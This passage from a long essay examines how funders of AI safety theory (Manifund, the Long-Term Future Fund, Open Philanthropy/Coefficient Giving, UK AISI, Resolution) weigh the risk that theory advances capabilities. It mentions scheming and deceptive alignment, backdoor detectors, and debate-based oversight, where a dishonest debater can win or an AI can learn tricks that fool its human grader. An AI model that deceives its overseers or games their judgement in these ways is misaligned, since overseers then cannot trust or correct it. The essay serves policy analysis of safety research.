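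Nielsen argues that alignment research hastens that day by making AI a better product. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots often behaved offensively, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to welcome it. ChatGPT's success then helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. Nielsen expects later alignment techniques to follow the same pattern, while militaries and others adapt them to build systems with fewer restraints. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

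If he is right, the formula's value for B is too high. Suppose solving alignment brings a benefit of 1 but also causes 0.4 of harm by speeding up the arrival of dangerous technology. B is then 0.6, and the net value at k = 0.2 falls from +0.02 to −0.004. If the harm outweighs the benefit, B is negative and the grant is a mistake even if theory does not advance capabilities.

In June 2025 Nielsen added a postscript responding to critics, some of whom had taken him to mean that people should build AI without aligning it. He replied that alignment is a subsidiary goal, and that pursuing it blindly can damage the main goal of safety. He compared it to weight training for a swimmer, who should strengthen weak arms but won't reach the Olympics by only lifting weights.

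Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, made a stronger reply. He argued that if one superintelligent system ends up in control of everything, an outcome known as a singleton, what happens to everybody will depend on its aims, so alignment really is the goal. Nielsen answered that even then alignment is one subsidiary goal among several, and that companies will always supply plenty of it. He suspected that the focus on alignment had sped up the approach to a singleton while also making one less likely, and called the issue "genuinely very complicated". This doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because if a singleton is coming, whether it is aligned matters far more than whether it comes a few years earlier.

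Other critics trust society to deal with new dangers as they appear, as it did when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. Nielsen grants that this usually works, and that laws and institutions have improved greatly as people gained more destructive power. He doubts they can keep up with superintelligence, because some technologies arrive too suddenly. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

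Nielsen's advice on what to work on depends largely on who else will do the work. Companies already pay for alignment research because it improves their products, so he would have other people work on governance, slowing AI down, and defences against dangerous technology. This part of his argument is weaker against theory, because companies pay for less of it. Resolution says that most safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to a few bets, most of them purely empirical. The worry about acceleration is harder to dismiss, because Resolution hopes that a better understanding of deep learning will improve how developers align frontier models, including the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a product, and a company could sell the improved model.

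### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 says about k

The plateau that would make Murfet reconsider hasn't appeared. In 2026 Resolution, which he co-founded, pointed to rapid improvement since late 2025 in coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. It also reported that frontier models had begun to do mathematical research. Its most dramatic example was the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

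This is evidence that k is lower than it looked in 2024. Murfet thought the obstacle people most often imagined was a gap between the reasoning current models can easily represent and the reasoning people do. Research mathematics is a demanding test of that reasoning, and as far as outsiders can tell, models became able to do it without a new theory of how networks learn.

How far k should fall depends on where a block would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder began with k at 0.4. If there is no block ahead, fast progress in 2025 and 2026 was certain. If there is one, progress might still have been fast because companies hadn't reached it yet, and the funder gives that a chance of 0.5. Bayes's rule gives the new value of k:

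k = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.25

That is below the break-even point of 0.3, so the grant now looks worthwhile. But a funder who thinks a block would come only just before AGI would have expected fast progress with or without one. If that funder puts the chance of fast progress given a block at 0.8 instead of 0.5, k falls only to about 0.35 and the grant still looks harmful.

Resolution's description of today's models suggests where a lack of theory might block capabilities at a late stage. The models can prove theorems and run experiments, but they lack the best human researchers' judgement about which ones are worth the effort. Resolution's view is that machines can learn this judgement too, but if they needed a new theory to learn it, capabilities would be theory-blocked after all.

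Fast progress also lowers q, because it leaves theorists less time. Resolution concedes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier, and calls the difficulty of doing so within two or three years "immense". It proposes automating much of the research and using theory to screen out false progress, and reckons that a proof is worth a thousand experiments.

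AI companies can automate research as well. If they got stuck for lack of a theory, they could use their own systems to look for it, so a theorem published by a safety group would matter less to them and H would be smaller. But the same systems could help them turn a published theorem into a better architecture more quickly, which would make H larger. Companies can also check capability gains by measuring a model's loss or revenue, whereas checking alignment still depends on fallible human judgement. Automated research may therefore lead to a theory's commercial uses before its safety uses.

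Soares's point about short timelines is stronger now than in 2018, when he declined to rely on it, but it also applies to the benefits of theory. If AGI is a few years away, a theory that needs a decade to influence capabilities will probably also come too late for alignment. The best candidates for safety money are then theories that researchers can apply directly to the models companies are training now, but companies could also use those theories most easily.

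## How grantmakers screen theory proposals

Researchers can apply to a small fund (such as the Long-Term Future Fund), persuade an expert who has a budget to give away (as on Manifund), or answer a public call that lists the research a funder wants (as with Open Philanthropy). In these three examples, an applicant made the clearest public statement about spillover.

### A small fund and its references

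In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence and its alignment. This was the largest of the ten grants in its regular round, which totaled about $355,000. Kosoy's "learning-theoretic" agenda is related to deep learning theory but deals with learning agents in general. Both are hard for grantmakers to evaluate because few people can judge the mathematics.

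Fund manager Oliver Habryka explained the grant for Kosoy's research in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020). He admitted that he didn't fully understand her agenda. He relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and elsewhere. Almost all of them thought the approach was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising. Habryka also knew some of Kosoy's earlier research and her critiques of other people's work. He was more excited about this grant than any other in the round, and said it had been very hard to find alignment researchers he wanted to fund.

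His explanation doesn't mention capability spillover. This omission is only weak evidence that nobody considered it, because the fund published the referees' overall verdict but not their reasoning. The fund also showed its reports to grantees before publication and thought carefully about what to include.

Some of the fund's managers gave their views later, in a public exchange with a potential donor who would have given $300,000 to $400,000 but suspected that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. One manager, speaking personally, replied that nobody could promise a donation would do more good than harm, and that the most obvious way it could do harm was by advancing capabilities more than safety. The manager thought the fund's grantmakers were all aware of this risk but probably disagreed about how much weight to give it and which projects were riskiest. The manager also conceded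 that the fund hadn't kept good track of grants that turned out badly.

Another manager at the fund, who had recently handled the most AI safety evaluations, was less worried that safety research would advance capabilities as a side effect. This manager argued that when people from the safety community had advanced capabilities, nearly all of them had been trying to. The one exception was some applied work on RLHF, a training method used for ChatGPT. The manager guessed that research aimed at a goal does about ten times as much for it as research that helps only incidentally. If so, $100,000 of safety research would advance capabilities about as much as $10,000 of capabilities research, which is trivial next to what AI companies spend.

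This argument is reasonable for most safety grants but weaker for theory. The manager limited the guess to research that isn't foundational, and deep learning theory is among the most foundational research on neural networks. If one basic insight ended a stall in AI progress, as Murfet feared, the size of its effect would depend little on how much the research cost.

These comments describe what individual managers consider, not a rule. If managers weigh spillover differently, whether a theorist gets funded may depend on which manager reviews the application.

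### Regranting and the first money for Timaeus

Regranting gives even more discretion to individuals. On the nonprofit Manifund's website, donors divide their money among experts called regrantors, who choose the final recipients and publicly explain each grant. Manifund's staff screen the grants, and when the programme began they expected the process to take less than two weeks. Manifund (2025) advised regrantors that good grants are often "local, small & fast", where "local" means within the regrantor's own network.

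In 2023 the team that became Timaeus asked for money on Manifund for a six-month study of developmental interpretability, which tries to understand a network by watching its internal structure form during training. The team wanted to know whether phase transitions, the sudden jumps that singular learning theory predicts, explain how that structure arises. In response to the question "How could this project be actively harmful?", they wrote that the work "could inadvertently accelerate capabilities", as other kinds of interpretability could. They declined to describe how this might happen. They thought the risk was quite low for the next year but were less confident about the longer term, so they included a fellowship for assessing capability risks and listed a confidential assessment among the project's goals.

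The answer was candid, and withholding the details made sense, because a list of ways to use SLT to build better AI systems would be an infohazard in Conjecture's sense. But it gave donors little information unless they asked in private. The reassurance also covered only the next year, while the team expected developmental interpretability, if it succeeded, to become one of the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years. Most of the risk would then come later, in the period they were less sure about.

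The six months should have been over, or nearly over, when Filan interviewed Murfet in May 2024. If the team had done the assessment by then, Murfet apparently still lacked a systematic way to weigh the risk.

Four regrantors funded the study. Richardson (2025) puts the total at $143,200 in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review of past grants for Manifund, while Timaeus put it at $142,000. Evan Hubinger was the main funder. Ryan Kidd gave $20,000 and Marcus Abramovitch gave $10,000, so by Richardson's total, Hubinger and Rachel Weinberg gave the remaining $113,200. Weinberg had offered to add 10% to what another regrantor gave, and Hubinger accepted.

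Kidd co-directs MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, and has a doctorate in physics. He thought the approach was promising and underexplored, and hoped it would eventually help people predict and steer dangerous capabilities such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned with its makers' aims but isn't. He also liked that it could draw physicists and mathematicians into AI safety. Hoogland had told him that one paper would cost about $40,000, roughly a year of a research assistant's time, and Kidd chose to fund half because that was what he could afford. The team needed the money within a week to hire another assistant.

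He had reservations because Hoogland was young to run a research organisation, Murfet was new to AI safety, and the University of Melbourne might not be the ideal home for the team. He also didn't feel he entirely grasped the research direction, even after reading several of their posts and watching several talks. He didn't mention spillover, and he probably couldn't have judged what a company might do with a theory he only partly understood.

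The priorities on Kidd's Manifund profile include neglected work with "a good safety/capabilities trade-off". In later comments, he worried that graduates of a weekend course in safety engineering might go on to work on capabilities, and that an incubator for safety organisations might help projects that mostly advanced capabilities. He recommended that the incubator recruit an adviser experienced in evaluating dual-use safety research, which could advance either safety or capabilities.

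Manifund gives regrantors headings for their comments: the main points in favour, the main reservations, how they decided on the amount, and any conflicts of interest. A regrantor can raise spillover as a reservation, but there is no heading for responding to what the applicant wrote about harm. Manifund therefore published Timaeus's warning without making sure that any regrantor responded to it.

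Another weakness of local grants is that a mentor who admires a project isn't well placed to look for its dangers. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Kidd disclosed that Hoogland had been a scholar there but didn't consider this a conflict of interest. Richardson calls Hubinger's grant the "sweet spot" for regranting, since a donor can see from public information that Hubinger does good work but can't know which of his former students deserve money. Hubinger's knowledge of his students is a good reason to trust his judgment on whether Hoogland would do good research, but a weaker reason to trust it on whether the research would help the wrong people.

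### How Manifund judged the result

In a review he calls low-confidence, Richardson counts the Timaeus grant among Manifund's best. He cites the novelty of applying SLT to alignment, a well-thought-out plan, a capable team and the chance of a large payoff if the idea proved right. He also thinks later papers confirmed the importance of phase transitions. He doesn't weigh spillover for this grant, though he does in the same review for a $200,000 grant to fund the research organisation Epoch AI's new benchmark, a standard test of AI systems.

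Richardson argues that a benchmark may give companies more material to train on, because they increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on problems with answers a machine can check. He points out that OpenAI commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had sole access to most of it, which suggests that OpenAI expected to benefit. Because Epoch kept the details of the new project confidential, he couldn't rule out the same problem. He acknowledges that people disagree about whether advancing capabilities is bad, but he believes it makes a global catastrophe more likely, so he liked the grant less.

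The difference may be reasonable, because a company had already paid for a similar benchmark, whereas nobody had shown that SLT could make a frontier model cheaper or better. But the review also shows that a possible route for spillover can easily count as success. Richardson is pleased that Timaeus gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Safety ideas have to reach those companies to do any good, and talks are a sensible way to get them there, but they also bring the theory directly to people who could use it to build stronger systems.

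### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

A public call lets a funder set conditions before anyone applies. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it expected to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if it received enough good applications. Of the 21 research areas listed, it starred eight that it was especially eager to fund, marked three with a dagger to show that it set a high bar for them, and left the other ten unmarked.

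"Theoretical study of inductive biases", the area closest to deep learning theory, has neither mark. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, like the preference for a straight line in Wilson's penalised polynomial. Open Philanthropy was still interested in other theoretical work. It starred a neighbouring area, which uses a model's internal activity to estimate the chance of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling, and called it a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds.

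The detailed guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), asks for work on three questions about inductive biases:

- why networks generalise well, especially to situations unlike their training data, and when they fail to;
- how likely scheming is to arise naturally, where a scheming model hides its real aims so that it can pursue them later;
- what kinds of internal structure networks tend to learn.

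One suggested project is to study how real deep learning differs from the idealised learner of singular learning theory, a gap Murfet had acknowledged. Another is to find limited kinds of data change under which theorists can predict a model's behaviour, since learning theory has been of little help when test data come from a different source than the training data.

Open Philanthropy thought researchers should answer questions about current models by experiment wherever they could. It wanted theory for questions that experiments can't settle, such as whether any input would make a model behave badly. It expected to need theory more as AI systems became more capable, partly because people might have reason to distrust the systems' answers. It accepted that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques, but thought there might still be enough time.

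The entry has one eligibility rule, which Open Philanthropy called real-world validity. Under this rule, proposals shouldn't rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic conditions, and researchers should check that their claims usually hold for real networks. The work also had to be of a kind that could feasibly apply to powerful systems such as language models. Open Philanthropy preferred, but didn't require, regular experiments that started with toy models and moved to real language models as early as possible. The entry has no rule on capability spillover.

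Real-world validity is a sensible condition, because a safety funder has little use for theorems about networks nobody builds. However, it favours the theory that companies could most easily use. The tuning method µP would easily meet the condition, though tuning isn't the subject of this area. Murfet and Troiani's result about idealised computers seems much less useful to a company and would be harder to justify under it.

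One of the suggested projects has a similar problem. Theorists' proofs that a network can perform some task often apply only to networks exponentially larger than those that manage it in practice, and Open Philanthropy was interested in research that would explain the gap. It conceded that such questions "aren't directly related to risks from powerful AI" but hoped the answers would lead to better theories of how networks learn. An exact account of how small a network can be and still perform a task would also interest any company that pays for computing power.

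Open Philanthropy put the dagger on more transparent architectures, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. It explained that these topics had attracted more interest than their tractability justified, or hadn't made clear progress, and that its staff might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. The dagger wasn't a warning about spillover either.

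Open Philanthropy did write a rule about commercial incentives in another area. Applicants who wanted to train models to do more of their reasoning in readable text had to go beyond what commercial researchers already had reason to do. This rule avoids funding work that companies would do anyway, but it doesn't exclude work that helps them. Still, it shows that a funder can ask applicants to consider how their work relates to the industry's, and Open Philanthropy could have asked theorists a similar question.

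Applicants first sent Open Philanthropy a 300-word expression of interest. If Open Philanthropy liked it, applicants supplied a research plan, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation. A small grant would usually be settled after a short video call, while larger ones required more discussion of the evaluators' "biggest concerns and uncertainties". Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Evaluators could have raised spillover in these conversations, but the published steps don't include this.

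### What the published reasons leave out

The table compares the three processes.

| | Long-Term Future Fund (Kosoy, 2020) | Manifund (Timaeus, 2023) | Open Philanthropy (call of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Fund managers, with outside references | Individual regrantors, with screening by staff | The funder's own evaluators |
| Main question | Do informed researchers think the work deserves money? | Does an expert with a budget believe in the project and the team? | Does the proposal fit a listed area and meet its conditions? |
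| What the public sees | One manager's reasons | The proposal and regrantors' comments | The conditions, before anyone applies |
| Spillover | Not in the reasons for the grant | In the applicant's answer about harm | Not in the entry on theory |

Most of the published reasoning is about q, the chance of success in the formula from the previous section. References, a good track record, a capable team and assumptions that hold for real networks make it more likely that a theory will work, but they don't help a funder judge whether a working theory would do more good than harm. Only Timaeus addresses this directly, in its answer about harm, and it gives no reasons that a donor could check.

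Early grants influence later funders, which is a reason to check even a small exploratory grant thoroughly. Otherwise the check might not be worth the trouble, since six months of work by a few people is unlikely to transform AI, and an expert review might take longer than the two weeks in which Manifund hoped to move the money. Hoogland told Richardson that the grant let the team start months earlier and, because it was public, showed other funders who was backing them and why. He was fairly sure it helped them get later money, including a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that Richardson puts at $500,000. In *When you donate can matter more than where*, Manifund complains of "funder chicken", where each funder waits for another to go first. When one does, the others may treat its decision as evidence that the project is sound.

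In January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant of $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses. The short public description in Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) says that understanding how data and architecture determine generalisation "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment", but doesn't mention spillover. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) now presents the first grant as a success, partly because Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which has $160 million. If the first regrantors didn't examine the spillover risk and later funders relied on their judgement, Timaeus could have grown from a six-month trial into part of a very large programme without any funder examining that risk properly. The public record doesn't show whether this happened.

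Refusing a grant doesn't always stop an idea, however. In a later project on Manifund, Timaeus proposed four studies, asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. Its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that Timaeus never built its planned detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, but that someone else independently completed a similar project. Other researchers also took up some of the main ideas behind another of the studies, on evaluating models. When several groups are close to the same result, rejecting one of them prevents less harm, and funding it brings less benefit.

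Funders could examine spillover more closely without slowing down much. Habryka already asked people who understood Kosoy's agenda whether it deserved money. A fund could also ask its referees who could use the theory first if it worked, and for what. Funders could follow Kidd's advice to the incubator and recruit someone experienced in evaluating dual-use research, which would help when every referee is a friend of the project. The funder could keep the answers confidential, as Timaeus wanted for its own assessment, but disclose that it had asked.

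## Large grants to theory organizations since 2025

Timaeus began in 2023 with about $142,000. In 2026 its leaders helped to found Resolution, which has a grant more than a thousand times as large. Resolution's other founders had run a British government programme in the years between.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project to applicants in the summer of 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 new backers had raised the total to over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Resolution's figure of £30 million may be rounded. The backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and four companies that sell AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about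 a fifth of the total.

UK AISI reports that it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Learning theory was one of several fields, which also included mathematics and economics.

Applications had to pass five tests: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. None covers capability spillover, though a reviewer could have raised it under one of them. The process did address a weakness of Manifund's regranting, where a mentor could fund his own former student. Each shortlisted applicant spent about three weeks improving the proposal with an AISI researcher, who then couldn't sit on the panel that judged it. The UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this exclusion was meant to avoid "advocacy bias". The institute planned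 to decide eight to ten weeks after the first deadline.

The institute said it would decide case by case whether applicants needed permission to publish, depending on the project and which backer was funding it. It expected ordinary grants to follow standard reporting rules. Companies could take venture capital instead of a grant, in which case they might have to protect commercial or sensitive information. Applicants could ask for dedicated hardware if their work needed it for security.

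Recipients keep their intellectual property but give the project a free licence that it can pass on to others. The licence matters much more for software than for theorems, which anyone can use once they are public. For theory, the reporting rules probably matter more than the licence. Recipients typically have a monthly call with their AISI researcher, so the institute has a good chance of hearing about a worrying result before it is public.

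In February the government promised a second round of *The Alignment Project* for summer 2026. By August UK AISI said on the project's website that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it still expected to make other academic grants. Several people who had run the project were at Resolution by then, which may be part of the reason.

### Questions that companies would also like answered

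Many of the questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the project's research agenda, are ones an engineer at a frontier lab might ask, such as why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, how networks stay accurate when engineers train them to run on coarsely rounded weights, and what determines the exponents in scaling laws.

The institute wants the answers for safety, hoping to forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, or which learning-rate schedule would push it towards harmful behaviour, so that developers can intervene before they spend the money and do the damage. But an answer about scaling exponents could also be worth a great deal to a company. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's team measured, halving the loss requires a model about 9,000 times larger. If a theorist found a way to raise the exponent to 0.1, halving the loss would require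 a model about 1,000 times larger. Nobody knows whether such a change is possible, but the agenda includes the question of what affects the exponent.

Other questions look more like Soares's interval arithmetic. For example, the institute asks how quickly a model loses its safety constraints during further training, and whether theorists can prove an upper limit on that rate. Such a proof would reassure a company but would not make its model more capable.

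The agenda also includes Kosoy's research. The institute wants a formal language for hypotheses that would let a computer find an agent's best plan efficiently, so that proofs about alignment would apply to systems that can run on real hardware. A complete solution would also show how to build an efficient planner, which makes it closer to probability theory, Soares's other analogy.

The risk therefore varies a lot between questions within one programme. This is a reasonable argument for setting publication terms case by case, provided someone considers spillover when setting them.

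### Why Resolution wants many bets

Irving argues for theory on the grounds that even the strongest models companies can experiment on are weaker than the ones that worry him. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he compared the problem to the board game Go. A program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. When a person grades the work of a much more capable AI, the AI may likewise learn tricks that work on that person.

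Companies hope to get round this with scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. One version is debate, where two models argue opposite sides and a person judges. When Irving was at OpenAI, his colleague Beth Barnes tested the idea with human debaters, who argued about physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the problems. She found several flaws in the rules and fixed all but one. A dishonest debater could still win with a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake neither debater could locate. The honest debater might sense that something was wrong but couldn't say where when challenged.

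Irving thinks that every form of scalable oversight may face this problem and that nobody has a good solution. Today's AI models are poor subjects for studying it because they can't sustain a debate for more than a few exchanges. A theorist can model much stronger debaters mathematically without waiting for a company to build them.

That is a good reason to study the problem mathematically, but it doesn't show which mathematics will help, so Resolution is trying several kinds at once. Its initial areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and personas (the more or less consistent characters that models take on). Resolution expects partial successes in one area to fill gaps in others. For example, singular learning theory might show when during training a developer can best influence a model. It wouldn't show what behaviour to aim for, but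 scalable oversight might. In turn, a proof from scalable oversight that honesty is the best strategy in a debate is useful only if training leads models to play that strategy, and learning theory might show whether it does.

Resolution argues that separate organisations working on these problems would share ideas too slowly. If they share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get about six exchanges. A large organisation can also afford better security, which companies may demand before they give outsiders access to their most capable models.

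Having several bets helps less if they tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Resolution has six bets, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Now suppose that every bet depends on automated research working, which has a 50% chance, and that each bet has a 20% chance of success if it does. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁶), or 37%.

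More bets also mean more chances of doing harm, and a funder who counts the extra chances of success should count these too. If each of six independent bets has a 5% chance of substantially advancing capabilities, the chance that at least one does is 26%.

### Why theory might be easier to automate

Irving's team at the institute had tried to bring more researchers into alignment, but Resolution will rely more heavily on AI systems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work, because models are best at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing proofs. He imagines researchers inventing definitions while models propose conjectures, prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical tests.

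He also hopes the mathematics will turn out to be shallow. He thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive in two to three years, so if alignment needs decades of deep theory-building, the theory will come too late. But perhaps nobody has yet found the right way to describe a system that reasons partly by explicit steps and partly by quick guesses, and a good definition might lead to progress within six months or a year.

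A proof's usefulness depends on its definitions. If a definition of honesty leaves out some way of misleading people, even correct proofs about it will have the same gap. Checking the proofs by computer doesn't help with this, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It accepts that its proofs will concern toy versions of real systems and will still need experimental tests. It is also not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not deliberately deceiving anyone.

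### What the $160 million depends on

When it launched, Resolution wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million, and at least ten times more if the early work went well. It later announced that Coefficient Giving had agreed to give it $160 million. That is four times what Coefficient Giving had expected to spend on its 2025 call for proposals, and about a hundred times its January 2025 grant to Timaeus.

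The grant has a base of $108 million. Whether Resolution gets the other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Resolution plans to regrant a small part of the base to good alignment research elsewhere and to shared infrastructure for the field.

These details come from Resolution's announcement, not a grant agreement. The only conditions Resolution mentions are hiring and compute. It also says it intends to publish openly and quickly, subject to dual-use review, and Irving wants it to celebrate a proof that some approach fails as much as a proof that one works. Coefficient Giving may have written some of these intentions into the contract, but the announcement is no evidence that it did.

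Resolution says it will spend its computing budget on using existing models and on small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs!" It's reassuring that Resolution doesn't plan to build a frontier model of its own, but this limit does less to prevent its theory from helping companies build theirs. With µP, engineers tune a large model by experimenting on a small one, so a group can discover something very useful to companies without training a large model.

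Under the announced conditions, Resolution also gets more money if it hires successfully and needs more computing power, whether or not its procedures for handling dangerous results have kept up with its growth. Coefficient Giving could have tied part of the $52 million to an outside assessment of those procedures, and it could still ask for one before it releases the money.

### Six weeks and one funder

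Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirming the grant. The Alignment Project planned to take longer over grants that were mostly below £1 million. But Coefficient Giving already knew Timaeus from an earlier grant, and Irving had a long public record at OpenAI, DeepMind and the institute. A longer review would also have delayed the research. If superintelligence is two to three years away, a six-month review would use up a sixth to a quarter of the time left.

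A more serious problem is that there was little specific research to review. Resolution describes its list of areas as open and says the final portfolio will depend on which research directors join. Those directors will have substantial autonomy over what their teams study. No reviewer could judge the spillover from research that nobody had chosen yet, so a six-month review would hardly have been better than a six-week one. It would be more useful to check for spillover when a director proposes a new area and when a team has a result. Unless Coefficient Giving has arranged to be consulted at those points, it is relying largely on Resolution's own judgement.

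Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder for now. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, all of the bets would lose their funding at once, which partly defeats the purpose of having several. The regranting budget could also create conflicts of interest, because the outside theorists best able to criticise Resolution's work may hope for money from Resolution or Coefficient Giving.

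A single funder can control spillover more easily, however, because an organisation with five funders can do without the one that sets the strictest conditions. Resolution plans to raise larger sums from a mixture of sources once it has shown that partly automated research works. Coefficient Giving therefore probably has the most influence now, before anyone knows how productive that research will be.

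### How automated theory could spill over

Resolution's founders want AI models to learn the judgement about research that models still lack. They plan to bring experts together, give them many chances to exercise that judgement, and gather data that models can learn from. This data may be more useful to an AI company than a theorem.

Irving's own forecast suggests why this is risky. He thinks the main uncertainty about superintelligence in the next few years is whether models will become good at tasks that a computer can't easily check, and he expects companies to achieve this mostly by collecting more and better data. Records of how first-rate scientists choose research problems seem like very good data for this. Resolution also hopes to share its automation tools with other alignment groups, which would help them but make the tools harder to contain. A dual-use review limited to papers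 would miss both the data and the tools.

Scalable oversight has a similar problem, because a method that lets AI systems grade work too difficult for people can make a model safer but can also supply the training signal for making it more capable. Irving expects companies' trial-and-error improvements in oversight to help them build models that surpass human level. He worries that they will choose a method that works for capabilities but fails for alignment, and he wants Resolution to be able to tell them which methods fail. Better advice does mostly good if companies will surpass human level anyway, but it might be what allows them to do so if they would otherwise get stuck. Murfet described the same uncertainty for deep learning theory.

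Companies may not want to use some of Resolution's results. Irving thinks the methods that work for alignment could be more expensive than those that don't, and two to ten times slower. A company racing its rivals would be reluctant to use such a method, so there would be little spillover, but also little benefit unless governments or the companies themselves slowed the race. Irving thinks they should have done so already.

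Irving says the companies do hardly any theory, which is one of his main reasons for founding Resolution. If he is right, they are less likely to soon find Resolution's theoretical insights themselves, even though they are far larger and are automating research. The more Resolution's work differs from theirs, the more good it can do and the more any spillover matters.

### Money from OpenAI and Anthropic

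Resolution expects that there may soon be other large funders besides Coefficient Giving. It foresees an "enormous influx of philanthropic capital" from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, and from Anthropic's shareholders after the company goes public.

AI companies already fund some theory directly, as OpenAI does through the Alignment Project. OpenAI's stated reason is that today's dominant methods might not scale, in which case the world would need outside groups doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". This reason is sensible and close to Resolution's own, but a company might also give it if it wanted cheap access to ideas its own staff weren't pursuing. Both motives would lead to the same grants, so the motive can't be inferred from the grants.

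Donations from a foundation or from shareholders are further removed from a company's research plans, but the donors may still have a financial interest in the results. Resolution's founders stayed outside the companies partly because they might need to warn the public that alignment is harder than the companies think. If they proved that Anthropic's approach to oversight would fail with more capable models, the proof could lower the value of Anthropic's shares, including any a donor still held. A donor who had sold the shares would not have this conflict of interest, but the OpenAI Foundation would have a similar one for as long as it kept its stake in OpenAI.

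AI shares are likely to be worth most when AI is advancing quickly, so such donations would provide more money for alignment when it was most urgent. If progress stalled, the shares would probably fall and donations with them, which would reduce funding for new theory when Murfet thinks it would be most dangerous. But shareholders would then also have the strongest financial reason to pay for a theory that might end the stall, so a theorist offered money at that point would have to question the donor's motives.

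More funders would also make it harder for any one of them to stop a project. A refusal on grounds of spillover may be final when only one funder supports large theory programmes, but if there are four, the applicant can go to the others and needs only the least worried one to agree. Funders could reduce this problem by sharing their confidential assessments with each other, at least for the largest grants.

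Extra money might not produce many more theorists. Resolution says a shortage of experienced people to found new teams already limits how much funders can spend, and admits that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. Much of the new money could therefore go to computing power and automated research, where funders have the least experience judging what might spill over.

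## Withholding results by default: MIRI and Conjecture

Funders mostly let researchers decide what to publish. MIRI and Conjecture both wrote policies that make secrecy the default. MIRI announced in November 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Conjecture published a longer, stricter policy in July 2022.

### What MIRI decided

Under the 2018 policy, most of MIRI's results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually decide to release a result because it expected publication to have a specific safety benefit. Researchers could keep a result private without showing that it was dangerous.

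A researcher with a new idea could tell colleagues at once and consider later whether it was dangerous. If the idea seemed worth sharing, MIRI could choose an audience, such as the general public, another closed safety group, or an organisation strongly committed to security and the common good. The announcement doesn't specify who would decide, how long a decision should take or what a researcher could do about a refusal.

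Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the most extreme reaction yet to researchers' worries about openness. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers publicly online before peer review. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences.

The policy is a precedent for deep learning theory, not an example of it, because MIRI's work was conceptual and, by its own account, not particularly focused on deep neural networks. MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", meaning getting to the point where people can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Its newest projects used software, much of it written in the programming language Haskell, to test ideas about how an AI system might reason in ways people could follow. MIRI guessed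 that most outsiders would see no practical use in any of it.

### Why MIRI preferred secrecy

One reason was that it is hard to predict what an insight will lead to, which Soares illustrated with interval arithmetic and probability theory. MIRI had already struggled with this over logical induction, its method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure the method wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

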